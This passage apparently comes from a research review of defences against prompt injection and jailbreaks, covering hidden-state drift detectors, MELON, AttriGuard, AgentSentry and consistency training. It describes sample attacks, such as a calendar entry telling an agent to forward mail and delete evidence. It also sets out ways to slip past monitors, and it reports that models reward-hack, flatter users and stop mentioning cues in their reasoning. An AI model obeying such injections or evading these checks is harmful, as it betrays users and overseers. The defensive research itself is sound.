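The priming prompt may be unnecessary. On Mistral 7B, a linear probe reached an AUC of at least 0.995 without it at every layer tested except the first. The check would then add almost no computation, since the model has to process the request and the email anyway.

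### Which text raises the signal

Ordinary documents often contain questions that nobody expects the model to answer. Abdelnabi and colleagues tested this with pairs of texts that contained the same question. The poisoned version told the model to answer it ("please answer: what's the capital of France?"), while the clean version worked the question into the text and answered it ("you may be wondering: what's the capital of France? The answer is Paris").

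The probe told the two apart with an AUC of 0.989 to 0.997 at the middle and late layers of Phi-3 3.8B, but only 0.618 and 0.577 at the two earliest layers tested. The AUC at those early layers had been at least 0.98 when the clean texts contained no such questions. The early layers seem to register that a question is present, while later ones also reflect whether the text tells the model to answer it.

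A harmless document can also raise the signal if it resembles a set of commands, and a clearer user request can lower it again. In another test, Mixtral summarised 1,000 conversations between people and ChatGPT, which were full of instructions to a chatbot. The average distance between the before and after states was 1.15, compared with 0.55 for clean text and 1.57 for poisoned text. When the request included a firm instruction to ignore any instructions in the conversation, the distance fell to 0.54.

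Comparing against the earlier state also removes some misleading clues. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) describes a linear probe that reads only the state after the text, without subtracting the earlier state. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, tested this kind of probe on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates an agent working in banking, travel booking, Slack and an office workspace. They found that the usual test is too easy, because a classifier given only the position in the conversation and the lengths of the texts reached an AUC of 0.91 to 0.98.

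They then paired each attack with a clean twin, the same moment in the same task without the injection. In applications the probes had seen in training, the standard probe flagged a median of 80% of these twins across six models. Adding twins and harmless look-alikes to the training data, and changing the classifier, reduced this to 17%.

TaskTracker's subtraction keeps the conversation fixed, as Kale and Vishwanath point out, so position should be less of a problem. Length could still be a problem, because each poisoned training text was longer than its clean counterpart. Abdelnabi and colleagues guarded against this by including clean test documents with several paragraphs. They also tried two hand-written ways of evading TaskTracker, but neither worked. They later opened it to attack in a public contest.

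A defender can also avoid setting a threshold by correcting every document. *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) finds a direction in the residual stream by comparing runs in which a model follows an embedded instruction with otherwise identical runs in which it doesn't. It then subtracts this direction from the hidden state of every token that a tool returns. Across five open models, this cut the share of AgentDojo runs that an attacker took over from 10–49% to 0.6–7.9%. The models kept at least 93% of their performance on harmless tasks, but lost more on some tasks that required reasoning about the corrected text.

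### Noticing an instruction and obeying it

TaskTracker's distances were about the same whether the model followed, refused or ignored the injected instruction. The detector therefore shows that the model has registered an instruction, but not whether the attack is working.

In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) found that other internal signals differ in whether they better detect attacks the model obeys or attacks it doesn't. They tested five methods, not including TaskTracker, on 2,000 attacks against each of two newer open models. On Qwen3.6-35B, a method that measures how much attention shifts away from the user's task had an AUC of 0.949 for attacks the model obeyed and 0.691 for those it didn't. A probe trained to detect the presence of an injection had AUCs of 0.637 and 0.898, respectively. The highest AUC from any method over all attacks was 0.836 on Qwen3.6-35B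 and 0.935 on Gemma 4.

Which signal is more useful depends on how the defender responds to an alarm. If the defender can easily remove the suspicious passage, flagging every injection makes sense. If an alarm ends the user's task, it is better to raise one only when the agent is about to obey an injection.

### MELON compares actions instead of states

Zhu and colleagues designed MELON for the second case. An agent acts through tool calls, such as a command to send an email or create a calendar entry. Normally, the next tool call depends on the user's request. Once the agent is following an injected instruction, the call depends mainly on the text the agent has read, and should stay the same even if the user's request changes. MELON tests this by replacing the request with a neutral one and running the agent again.

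TaskTracker's reference run leaves out the untrusted email, so a difference between the runs is the warning sign. MELON's second run instead keeps the email and leaves out the trusted request, so the warning sign is agreement between the runs.

The neutral prompt asks the agent to summarise a file and to follow any instructions in it. This invites the agent to obey the attacker, so that a hidden instruction shows up in the second run as a tool call. MELON only records these calls and never executes them. At each step, it does the following:

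1. Put all the tool outputs so far into one file.
2. Run the agent on the file with the neutral prompt, and add any tool calls it proposes to a stored list.
3. Run the agent normally and collect the tool calls it proposes.
4. Reduce each call to a short description with only the details that matter for security. For an email, this is the recipient but not the message.
5. Convert the descriptions to lists of numbers and calculate the cosine similarity between each normal call and each stored one.
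6. If any similarity exceeds 0.8, stop the agent. Otherwise, execute the normal calls.

Suppose the user in the opening example also asks the assistant to put the flight in the calendar. The similarity figures here are invented.

| Step | Normal run proposes | Masked run proposes | Highest similarity with the list | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the agency's email | Nothing | – | Executed |
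| 2 | Create a calendar entry for the flight | Send an email to the stranger | 0.35 | Executed |
| 3 | Send an email to the stranger | Nothing new | 1.00 | Agent stopped |

The stored list is needed at step 3 because the masked run has no user task and starts the attacker's task right away, while the normal run finishes the user's task first. Comparing only calls from the same step would have missed the match. If the email were clean, the masked run would only write a summary and the list would stay empty.

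Zhu and colleagues chose not to have MELON raise an alarm as soon as the masked run proposes any call, because many injections fail and stopping the agent in those cases would interrupt a task that was going well.

### Results, cost and mistakes

Zhu and colleagues used the version of AgentDojo with 97 user tasks and 629 attack cases. The table gives averages over four kinds of attack, first without a defence and then with MELON.

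| Model | Attack success | User tasks completed under attack | User tasks completed without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16.1% → 0.2% | 69.1% → 58.8% | 80.4% → 68.0% |
| o3-mini | 15.8% → 1.0% | 46.5% → 36.3% | 57.7% → 50.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 28.5% → 1.3% | 54.7% → 46.3% | 74.9% → 63.9% |

The most effective attack on GPT-4o was a message written as if it came from the user, which succeeded 51.0% of the time. MELON reduced this to 0.95%, but the share of user tasks completed fell from 54.1% to 32.9%, because the agent gives up the whole task when MELON detects an attack. MELON worked much better when the user's request was repeated after every tool output. GPT-4o then completed 68.7% of tasks under attack, averaged over all four kinds of attack, and attacks succeeded 0.3% of the time.

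Comparing only tool calls was the most important design choice. When Zhu and colleagues compared the agent's full responses, including text, the impostor message succeeded 17.3% of the time. The masked runs roughly double the number of model calls, but they can run in parallel with the normal runs.

On harmless tasks, MELON raised nine false alarms with GPT-4o, a rate of 9.3%. In one, the user asked the agent to pay a bill saved in a file that gave an amount and an account number. Both runs proposed the same payment, so MELON stopped it. Zhu and colleagues argue that all nine cases are real risks, because the user told the agent to act on text that nobody had checked. This is a fair warning about forged bills, but paying bills is one of the main things people would want such an agent to do. MELON can't distinguish a command the user asked the agent to follow from one an attacker slipped in,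 because its second run leaves out the user's request, the only evidence that would separate them.

Zhu and colleagues also examined 66 attacks that MELON missed. In 73% of them, the attacker could succeed without a tool call, for example by having the agent's reply urge the user to make an expensive purchase. In another 15%, the normal run reused information it already had while the masked run looked it up again, so the two runs' tool calls didn't match.

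### What the "provable" claim covers

The paper's title calls MELON a provable defence. The proof concerns an extended version that uses n different neutral prompts, averages the similarity between the normal action and the n masked ones, and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold θ. Let μ_B be the expected similarity for harmless actions and μ_V the expected similarity for hijacked ones. If μ_B < θ < μ_V, then

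false positive rate ≤ exp(−2n(θ − μ_B)²)

false negative rate ≤ exp(−2n(μ_V − θ)²)

These are standard bounds on how far an average is likely to fall from its expected value. For n = 100, μ_B = 0.3, μ_V = 0.7 and θ = 0.5, both bounds equal exp(−8), or about 0.00034. The paper gives 0.00018, which appears to be an arithmetic error.

The MELON experiments use one neutral prompt, so n = 1. With the other values unchanged, the bound is exp(−0.08), or about 0.92, which guarantees almost nothing. Doing a hundred masked runs at every step would take a lot of compute. The bounds also assume that the n results are independent, but all the runs use the same model and read the same injected text, so an injection that escapes detection with one prompt may well escape it with the others.

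The proof's most important assumption is that hijacked actions resemble the masked ones on average. An attacker can try to break this assumption, for instance by writing an instruction that the agent follows only when it sees the user's real request. The theorem shows that averaging makes a working signal more reliable, but doesn't show that the signal works against any particular attack.

### Keeping the request and weakening the text

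Later defences keep the user's request in the second run and change the untrusted text instead. In *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a language model rewrites everything the tools return. It turns structured data into plain sentences, and commands into reported statements, so that "You should send the report" becomes "The text states that the report should be sent." This keeps the information, but the text no longer addresses the agent.

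AttriGuard then reruns the agent's latest step with the same request and earlier actions, but with the rewritten text. If a tool call the agent originally proposed doesn't appear in the rerun, AttriGuard blocks it and tells the agent to carry on with the user's task. If the agent calls the same tool with different details, another model judges whether the original call still fits the request. Here, a difference between the runs is the warning sign, as in TaskTracker.

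This logic works better for the bill example. The rewritten file would still state the amount and the account, and the user's request would still give the agent a reason to pay, so the agent should make the payment.

In tests with four models, AttriGuard stopped every static attack on AgentDojo. These tests left out 62 of 944 attack cases, in which the attacker only wanted the agent to write something or the user had handed full control to the outside text. Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 67.4% of harmless tasks with the defence and 57.6% without it, while Llama-3.3-70B dropped from 59.8% to 54.3%. Tasks took about three times as long with the defence. AttriGuard was less effective when it only converted structured data and left the commands alone, with 12.2% of one kind of attack succeeding against GPT-4.1-mini. Attackers who knew the defence had far less success against AttriGuard than against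 MELON.

Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, measure influence by degree. They calculate how likely the agent is to choose an action with everything in place, then remove the user's request or one piece of outside text at a time:

influence of X = log P(action | everything) − log P(action | everything except X)

Suppose the probability of emailing the stranger is 0.80 with the full context, 0.70 without the user's request and 0.01 without the agency's email. The request has an influence of 0.13 and the email 4.38, so the email is driving the action. CausalArmor cleans the email and also deletes the reasoning the agent wrote after reading it, since that reasoning could lead the agent back to the attacker's command.

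### Removing the instruction and carrying on

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSentry*, combine MELON's masked run with a cleaned version of the text. Each time a tool returns something and the agent proposes its next action, the system goes through these steps:

1. Replace the user's request with a question about whether the text is trying to direct the agent. If it is, the model quotes the passage and states the action it calls for.
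2. Delete the quoted passage.
3. Repeat the agent's step with the real request and the cleaned text.
4. Repeat the question with the cleaned text.
5. If the agent's proposed action disappears in step 3 and the attacker's action disappears in step 4, discard the proposal and continue from the cleaned text.

Two further rules look for influence that builds up over several steps and for actions that match an earlier hidden instruction.

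In one AgentDojo task, the user wanted to schedule a lunch. A calendar entry contained an instruction to read the user's unread email, forward it to the attacker and delete the evidence. AgentSentry found the instruction immediately, but the agent first looked up a contact and then created the lunch event. AgentSentry allowed both actions because the agent still proposed them with the instruction removed. The agent then tried to read the unread email. It didn't propose this action with the instruction removed, so AgentSentry blocked it, and the agent finished without accessing the email.

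Zhang and colleagues tested the defences on a newer version of AgentDojo with 949 attack cases. The table gives results for GPT-4o, averaged over three kinds of attack. False positives are harmless tasks in which the defence intervened.

| Defence | Attack success | User tasks completed under attack | User tasks completed without attack | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.2% | 50.4% | 78.4% | 0% |
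| MELON | 1.0% | 30.3% | 56.7% | 23.7% |
| CausalArmor | 12.2% | 55.9% | 71.1% | 57.7% |
| AttriGuard | 4.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% | 25.8% |
| AgentSentry | 0% | 74.1% | 76.3% | 2.1% |

AgentSentry also stopped every attack on GPT-3.5-turbo and Qwen3-Max, with false positive rates of 5.2% and 4.1%. With no successes in 949 attempts, the true success rate for attacks of this kind could still be as high as 0.39%. The other defences did worse here than in their developers' own tests, where AttriGuard stopped every attack and MELON raised false alarms on 9.3% of harmless tasks with the same model. Those tests used a different benchmark version and different attacks, and developers usually know how to get the best results from their own system, so the ranking needs confirmation from a group with no defence of its own in the comparison.

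The benefit of continuing after an alarm is clearer. In a test with Qwen3-Max, both the full AgentSentry system and a version that stopped the task at each alarm blocked every attack, but the agent completed 92.3% of user tasks with the full system and only 55.4% with the other version. On harmless tasks, AgentSentry took about 2.2 times as long as the undefended agent and used 2.5 times as many tokens.

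Longer tasks were harder to protect. Zhang and colleagues built 96 attacks in which the harmful instruction took effect late, stayed in the agent's memory or came in pieces from several sources. Of these, 11 succeeded against AgentSentry, 32 against MELON, 37 against CausalArmor and 71 against AttriGuard. MELON stopped the others only by blocking the emails that users had asked the agent to send.

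These replays also have trouble with false information that contains no instruction. If an attacker changes the account number on a bill, there is no command to weaken or delete, so the payment appears in both runs. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their replay doesn't check whether a plausible detail is true. A bank or payment system would have to verify the account separately.

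## Can a model learn to keep the hidden state it has on the clean prompt?

Corrections made while a model is running, such as NeuroArmor's and ShiftDC's, rely on a reference that only approximates the clean prompt. Irpan and colleagues tested an exact reference. They took questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and added a remark suggesting a wrong answer. Models often follow such remarks, a failing called sycophancy, in which a model agrees with users whether or not they are right.

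Suppose the clean prompt is "What is 2 + 2? (A) 4 (B) 5", and the wrapped prompt puts "My teacher says it's B" in front of it. Activation patching then works as follows:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and record the hidden state of every token at every layer.
2. Pad the shorter prompt at the start, so that the two prompts line up at the end.
3. Run the model on the wrapped prompt, overwriting its hidden states with the recorded ones.
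4. Let the model write its answer without further changes.

Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, avoided the suggested answer 49% of the time without patching and 86% of the time with it. Patching probably removed nearly all of the sycophancy. The model gets 61% of the unmodified questions right, so if its mistakes were spread evenly over the three wrong options, it would choose the suggested one 13% of the time without any hint. With patching, it chose that answer 14% of the time.

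Patching only layer 20 raised the figure to just 65%. Irpan and colleagues explain that patching more layers leaves fewer ways for the added text to affect the answer. Each token the model generates draws on the prompt's hidden states at every layer, and when only one layer is patched, the earlier layers still carry the user's suggestion.

A deployed system has no clean prompt to copy hidden states from, and it can't always make one by deleting the misleading text. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, point out that a model can infer a user's views from details scattered through a message, so there is no single passage to delete. But before deployment, developers have both the clean and misleading versions of their training prompts and can teach the model to treat them alike.

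### Training on hidden states

Irpan and colleagues' method, activation consistency training, teaches the model to produce the clean hidden states without patching. It minimises

loss = average over l and t of ‖hₗ,ₜ(wrapped; θ) − hₗ,ₜ(clean; θ₀)‖²

where l is the layer, t is the token, θ is the model's current parameters and θ₀ is its parameters before training. The clean states come from the original model and stay fixed. If both sides could change, the model could reduce the loss to zero by giving every prompt the same hidden states.

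With the two-number states used earlier, a clean state of (1, 0) and a wrapped state of (0.6, 0.8) give a loss of 0.4² + 0.8² = 0.80. If training moves the wrapped state to (0.9, 0.2), the loss falls to 0.05.

The loss covers only the tokens that both prompts share at the end. In the example, these are the question and its options, but not the remark about the teacher. If an attacker adds text after the request, the shared ending shrinks to the few tokens that close the user's message. Irpan and colleagues expected this to weaken the method, but it still reduced these jailbreaks.

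### Training on answers

The alternative is bias-augmented consistency training, which Chua and colleagues introduced in 2024. The model first answers the clean prompts. Developers then train it to give the same answers to the wrapped prompts, by minimising

loss = −Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | wrapped prompt, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

where y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the clean answer. This answer training needs no access to hidden states.

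In both methods, the targets come from the model itself, so nobody has to write example answers. The targets also match the model's current abilities. When Irpan and colleagues instead trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on old answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, its MMLU accuracy fell from 90.3% to 66.4%. When they trained it on its own answers, it scored 89.1%.

For the sycophancy experiments, the models were trained on question sets other than MMLU and tested on MMLU. The table shows how often each model avoided the user's wrong suggestion.

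| Model | Untrained | Activation training | Answer training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 64.0% | 61.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 82.4% | 80.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 73.3% | 74.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 80.1% | 79.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 86.7% | 89.2% |

The two methods did about equally well. On Gemma 2 2B, activation training produced about 40% of the improvement from full patching. Patching replaces every prompt state exactly, while training only brings the states in the shared ending closer to their targets.

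### Jailbreaks

For jailbreaks, the clean prompt is a plainly worded harmful request, and the wrapped prompt adds a role-play, a string of characters or a long list of harmless requests to it. Irpan and colleagues kept only the pairs in which the model refused the clean prompt but answered the wrapped one, which left 830 to 1,330 examples per model.

They measured attack success on two collections of jailbreaks and helpfulness on harmless requests that look dangerous. Each figure below is an average over two test sets.

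| Model | Attack success: untrained | Activation training | Answer training | Harmless requests answered: untrained | Activation training | Answer training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 46.8% | 19.4% | 9.5% | 82.5% | 81.6% | 79.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 57.9% | 19.1% | 10.5% | 83.9% | 85.4% | 81.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.1% | 57.8% | 27.0% | 93.8% | 94.8% | 89.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 66.0% | 47.5% | 14.7% | 95.1% | 97.1% | 91.2% |
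| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57.5% | 38.1% | 5.7% | 93.8% | 88.3% | 75.5% |

Answer training stopped far more attacks on every model, but made Gemini refuse about a quarter of the harmless requests. Gemini could refuse fewer in practice. Irpan and colleagues chose the training settings that best balanced safety and helpfulness on other test sets, and some milder settings caused fewer refusals. They also left out the usual training examples that teach a model to answer harmless requests that look dangerous. The helpfulness tests contain only 191 prompts, so small differences between the methods mean little.

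The two training methods also produced different kinds of refusal. One jailbreak prompt instructed Gemini to play a boastful expert who never declines a question, then asked how to extract a drug ingredient. After answer training, Gemini refused outright. After activation training, it stayed in character but gave only warnings about the law and the dangers.

### Safe answers without matching hidden states

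In sycophancy experiments on Gemma 3 4B, Irpan and colleagues found that answer training moved the wrapped states further from the clean ones as the model's answers improved. If safe behaviour required clean hidden states, answer training should have brought them closer. Activation training barely reduced the answer-training loss.

Patching in the clean hidden states removes most sycophancy, but the distance measurements show that a model can also learn to ignore a misleading remark while its hidden states still differ from those on the clean prompt. Large drift therefore doesn't always indicate a successful attack, and a detection threshold set before answer training may no longer suit the model afterwards.

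When trained on both losses at once, Gemini had an attack success rate of 6.6% and answered 75.7% of harmless requests, almost the same as with answer training alone. The activation loss had a weight of only 0.0001, because even small gradients from it can change a model's behaviour a lot. The answer loss may therefore have had most of the effect, and the experiment doesn't show whether a different balance between the two losses would help.

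### Models that reason before answering

Irpan and colleagues ran Gemini with its reasoning switched off. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) compares answer training and activation training on five models that write out their reasoning before answering. For these models, answer training has to teach the model to reproduce the whole chain of reasoning, often hundreds or thousands of tokens, while activation training still covers only the prompt.

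The jailbreaks reworded the entire request, so each shared only about six tokens with the clean prompt, all at the end. These are formatting tokens that close the user's message and open the model's turn. Matching hidden states at these tokens can still work because each state depends on all the text before it.

To protect ordinary behaviour, Shah and colleagues added a second term:

total loss = loss on attack pairs + λ · loss on harmless prompts

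For a harmless prompt, the target is the original model's response to that prompt or, in activation training, the original model's hidden states on it. The second term therefore penalises any change in how the model handles the prompt, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

With 100 attack pairs per model, activation training reduced the success rate of static jailbreaks to 4% or less on four of the five models. Shah and colleagues also applied activation training and answer training to prompt injection. The clean prompt was a task with clean data, and the wrapped prompt was the same task with an injected instruction. On GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, 4.4% of one set of static injections succeeded after answer training, compared with 29.6% after activation training.

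The order reversed when they trained a separate model to attack each defended model. These attacks succeeded against GPT-OSS-20B 57.4% of the time after answer training and 37.0% after activation training. Activation training also did better on three of the other four models, but on one of them, Gemma-4-E4B, neither method gave much protection. Irpan and colleagues' ranking of the two methods therefore doesn't hold for every model and attack.

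Shah and colleagues found that activation training shifted the hidden states at the start of the model's turn in roughly one direction. Adding this direction to the original model made it refuse jailbreaks, and subtracting it from the trained model made it comply with them again. The learned change resembles adding a safety direction to the hidden states, but it is stored in the model's parameters.

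### Training on attention and MLP states

The two main parts of a transformer layer are its attention heads, which set how much each token draws on the tokens before it, and its MLP (multilayer perceptron), which then processes each token separately. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained models to match the clean run in either the attention heads or the MLP. Both methods take their fixed reference from the original model.

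**Attention consistency training** compares how a head divides its attention in the two runs. If P is the division in the clean run and Q the one in the wrapped run, the loss is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M), where M = (P + Q)/2

Suppose a head gives 90% of its attention to the question and 10% to the answer options in the clean run, but 50% to each in the wrapped run. M then has 70% on the question and 30% on the options, and the divergence is about 0.10. It is zero when the two runs split attention identically, and its maximum is log 2 (about 0.69). The full loss averages the divergence over heads, tokens and layers.

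**MLP consistency training** compares the MLP's internal states, using one minus their cosine similarity:

loss = average over l and t of (1 − cos(mₗ,ₜ(wrapped), mₗ,ₜ(clean)))

where m is the MLP's internal state. Gautam and colleagues left the MLP's own parameters unchanged and adjusted only the attention parameters. The model therefore has to learn to pass the MLP information that produces the clean states.

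They measured sycophancy by how much a hint raised the chance that the model chose the suggested answer. The table shows what share of this effect remained after training, averaged over five open models.

| Training target | Unfamiliar kinds of hint | Hints on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | 78% | 95% |
| Residual stream (activation training) | 4% | 3% |
| MLP states | 19% | 10% |
| Attention | 1.9% | 8.5% |

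Training on any of the three internal targets nearly eliminated the effect, while answer training did far worse here than in Irpan and colleagues' experiments. That gap also appears on the two models both studies tested, Gemma 3 4B and Gemma 3 27B, so it more likely comes from differences in training or measurement than from the choice of models. Irpan and colleagues, for example, tried several learning rates for each method. None of the methods eliminated sycophancy in general. On a separate test of how models respond to users' stated opinions, models agreed with the user 90% of the time on average before training and still 78% to 84% of the time afterwards.

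Resistance to jailbreaks improved less. On ClearHarm, one of the collections that Irpan and colleagues had used, attention training reduced the average jailbreak success rate across five models from 35% to 27%, while answer and MLP training made almost no difference. With attention training, the average fell from 43% to 27% on four of the models, but the rate rose from 6% to 27% on Qwen3-4B. That model had refused nearly everything before training, so only 65 prompts had qualified for its training set. Small training sets may also explain why answer training failed here, since the other models had at most 175 prompts each.

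The three internal methods changed Gemma 3 4B in similar ways. At layer 13, the average changes they caused in the attention and MLP outputs had cosine similarities of about 0.75 to 0.79 with one another. Answer training caused a change that was almost unrelated to theirs at that layer and partly opposite to theirs at layer 28. In a patching test, Gautam and colleagues copied one hidden state at layer 26 from the activation-trained model into the original. This corrected the original's answers to 78% of the questions that it had got wrong by following the hint and the trained model had got right.

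### Where internal targets fail

Internal targets did much worse on two other threats. In a prefill attack, the attacker writes the first words of the model's reply, such as "Yes, absolutely", and the model continues from there. In the repeated-rejection test, a user rejects every answer for 20 turns without explaining why, and some models start producing text that resembles severe distress.

The second and third columns below show how many percentage points the prefilled words added to the rate of compliance with harmful requests. The last two show the share of Gemma 3 27B's replies at turn 20 that a judge model rated as highly distressed.

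| Training target | Prefill, Llama-3.1-8B | Prefill, Gemma 3 27B | Distress, general requests | Distress, maths puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52 | 36 | 62.4% | 89.3% |
| Residual stream (activation training) | 50 | 80 | 89.6% | 86.7% |
| Attention | 46 | 36 | 84.8% | 90.7% |
| MLP states | – | – | 88.8% | 94.7% |
| Answer | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The internal methods don't work against prefilling because each token in a transformer can draw only on earlier tokens, so words placed after the prompt can't change the prompt's hidden states. The clean and wrapped runs are therefore identical over the tokens they share, which makes the loss zero and leaves the model nothing to learn from. MLP training alone also made the model less coherent, so Gautam and colleagues combined it with answer training, and the combination again reduced the prefill effect to zero.

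Even a loss of exactly zero wouldn't explain why activation training made Gemma much more vulnerable, because training would then have left the model unchanged. Some other part of the training presumably caused the increase in vulnerability.

Shah and colleagues found that activation-trained models still refused jailbreaks after a compliant chain of reasoning had been inserted. That finding doesn't contradict these results, because Shah and colleagues' training pairs had different prompts, so the loss wasn't zero and the models could learn to refuse before any inserted text began. Gautam and colleagues' pairs differed only in the inserted text.

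With repeated rejection, the wrapped prompt is a long conversation but the clean prompt is only the original question, so most of the conversation has no clean counterpart to match. The desired behaviour is to stay calm over many turns, which also depends on the whole exchange. Answer training avoids both problems by giving the model an example of a calm reply.

Answer training can also generalize badly. After training on repeated rejection, Gemma became more willing to take on harmful personas when their biographies followed the question. Its average score for acceptable answers fell from 77.8 to 48.0 out of 100, while the internal methods left the score roughly unchanged. The effect of answer training on jailbreaks is unclear, because Gautam and colleagues describe the change from 0.49 to 0.87 as a rise in attack success in one place and a rise in refusals in another.

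### When the clean answer is bad

Neither loss measures whether the clean answer is right or safe. If a model gives dangerous instructions on the clean prompt, training it to behave the same way on the wrapped prompt only makes it give them more consistently. Irpan and colleagues therefore kept only the pairs in which the model had refused the clean prompt.

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, studied models that misbehave before consistency training starts. They first trained open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to show one of four faults:

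- **Sycophancy:** confirming a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem.
- **Reward hacking:** exploiting flaws in how a task is graded, for example by writing code that only passes the known tests.
- **Emergent misalignment:** giving harmful answers on many subjects after training on risky financial advice.
- **Spurious correlation:** judging a restaurant review by whether it mentions the ambience.

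They then applied seven kinds of consistency training and measured the fault again, in 602 runs. Five of the methods trained a model on its own answers, usually after selecting or revising them. The other two were activation training and answer training, each run 20 times per fault. The changes below are in percentage points.

| Fault | Average rate before | Activation training | Runs improved | Answer training | Runs improved |
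|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 76.1% | −55.2 | 20 of 20 | −48.5 | 19 of 20 |
| Emergent misalignment | 18.0% | −17.2 | 19 of 20 | −17.5 | 19 of 20 |
| Spurious correlation | 40.3% | +9.5 | 6 of 20 | −13.2 | 14 of 20 |
| Sycophancy | 77.6% | +18.8 | 2 of 20 | +10.0 | 7 of 20 |

Activation training made sycophancy worse in 18 of 20 runs. Answer training also raised average sycophancy, but its runs split 7 to 13, which could easily be due to chance. Africa and Mani say their results differ from Irpan and colleagues' because their own models were already sycophantic, so the clean answers were often sycophantic too. This explanation is plausible, but it fits their own example poorly, because the clean prompt there asks for a greatest common divisor without giving a user's answer for the model to agree with.

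A bad reference also can't explain why two of the other faults nearly always improved. Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training strengthens stable behaviour and suppresses unstable behaviour. Sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of praise and agreement, while reward hacking took many forms. When they compared two versions of Llama on the same prompts, the answers differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy.

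Loss of ability could explain much of the improvement. Average MMLU accuracy was 28% after activation training and 26% after answer training, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The other five methods left it at about 52%. A model that can barely answer questions may also be unable to exploit a test or give coherent harmful advice. It may also be worse at noticing a user's arithmetic mistake, so loss of ability could explain the rise in sycophancy too.

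The other five methods provide cleaner evidence of the risk. They raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points on a version of Llama-3.1-8B without instruction training, but lowered it by an average of 0.2 points on the instruction-trained version. A control that trained models on their own first answers, with no selection or revision, lowered sycophancy by 0.7 points across four models. The five methods usually reduced reward hacking in the smaller models, but increased it in all ten runs with 70-billion-parameter models, by an average of 23 points.

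Africa and Mani recommend correcting stable faults such as sycophancy before consistency training, then retesting the model at the size developers plan to deploy. They created all four faults artificially and did not test deliberate deception, so it is still uncertain how large the risk is in ordinary models.

### Cues that the model stops mentioning

A clean answer to a multiple-choice question never mentions a hint, because the clean prompt doesn't contain one. Training on clean answers therefore discourages the model from mentioning hints, even when they still influence it. This would make the model's written reasoning less useful to anyone monitoring it.

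Imran and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. They trained the models to resist one kind of misleading argument, then tested them on six kinds of cue. On questions where a cue still changed the answer to the one it favoured, both models mentioned the cue much less often after answer training, including cues of kinds they had not seen in training. Imran and colleagues argue that activation training creates the same pressure, since a model has to represent a hint internally to mention it, but they did not test this.

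Their alternative, rate matching, trains only on how often the model follows the cue. The model answers each version of a question 128 times. If p is the share of wrapped answers that follow the cue and p₀ is the share of clean answers that happen to choose the same option, each wrapped answer earns

reward = −(p − p₀)(T − p)

where T is 1 if the answer follows the cue and 0 if it doesn't. With p = 0.40 and p₀ = 0.05, following the cue earns −0.35 × 0.60 = −0.21 and resisting it earns −0.35 × (−0.40) = +0.14. The reward doesn't depend on the reasoning, so the model is free to mention the cue.

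Rate matching reduced cue-following on unfamiliar kinds of cue as much as answer training did in Llama, and by more in GPT-OSS. It did not significantly reduce mentions of any of these cues, though GPT-OSS did mention the training cue less often. Rate matching needed only 64 questions, compared with about 2,000 for answer training, but it required sampling 16,384 answers to those 64.

The method can also work without a clean prompt, for example by pulling the rates for several versions of a question towards their average. That average could still be bad if most of the versions mislead the model.

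### Ignoring context that matters

Training a model to ignore added text assumes that the text is irrelevant. Suppose a user writes, "I think it's B, because the question has a typo and should say 12." The remark suggests an answer, but it also corrects the question, and a good reply should account for the correction. In Irpan and colleagues' sycophancy pairs, the user always favoured a wrong answer, so the model never saw a case where the added text should have changed its response.

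Gautam and colleagues saw a related side effect when they trained a Gemma model not to take on personas from biographical facts. MLP training eliminated the behaviour for all 44 personas tested, but the average score for acceptable answers with harmless figures, such as Marie Curie, fell from 90 to 60. Answer training also eliminated the behaviour, and the score rose to 100.

Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that their models might learn to ignore too much. They found little harm to MMLU accuracy, but MMLU questions contain no added text, so they can't show whether a model has stopped using relevant remarks. For harmless requests, they recorded only whether the model refused, not whether its answer used the details in the prompt. A direct test would add useful corrections to some questions and misleading hints to others, then check whether the trained model still uses the corrections while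 ignoring the hints.

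## What happens when the attacker knows about the reference?

Suppose a defender blocks every input whose drift exceeds a threshold θ. An attacker who doesn't know this only has to make the model misbehave. An attacker who does know needs an input x that meets two conditions:

1. On x, the model does what the attacker wants.
2. The distance between h(x) and h(T(x)) is below θ, where T is the transformation that produces the reference input.

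The second condition differs for some defences. MELON reruns an agent without the user's request and raises an alarm when both runs propose the same tool call, so an attacker needs the two runs to propose different calls. ShiftDC corrects a picture's hidden state instead of blocking the request, so an attacker needs a picture whose attack still works after the correction.

### Four ways past the check

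An attacker can exploit at least four weaknesses:

- The attack survives the cleaning, so both runs go wrong in the same way. High-confidence attacks beat feature squeezing like this.
- The attacker keeps the drift small, as in the conversations that stayed close to NeuroArmor's reference and succeeded 13.5% of the time on Llama-3.
- The attack misleads the model that writes the reference. Jain and colleagues showed this by making a paraphraser return an attack string exactly.
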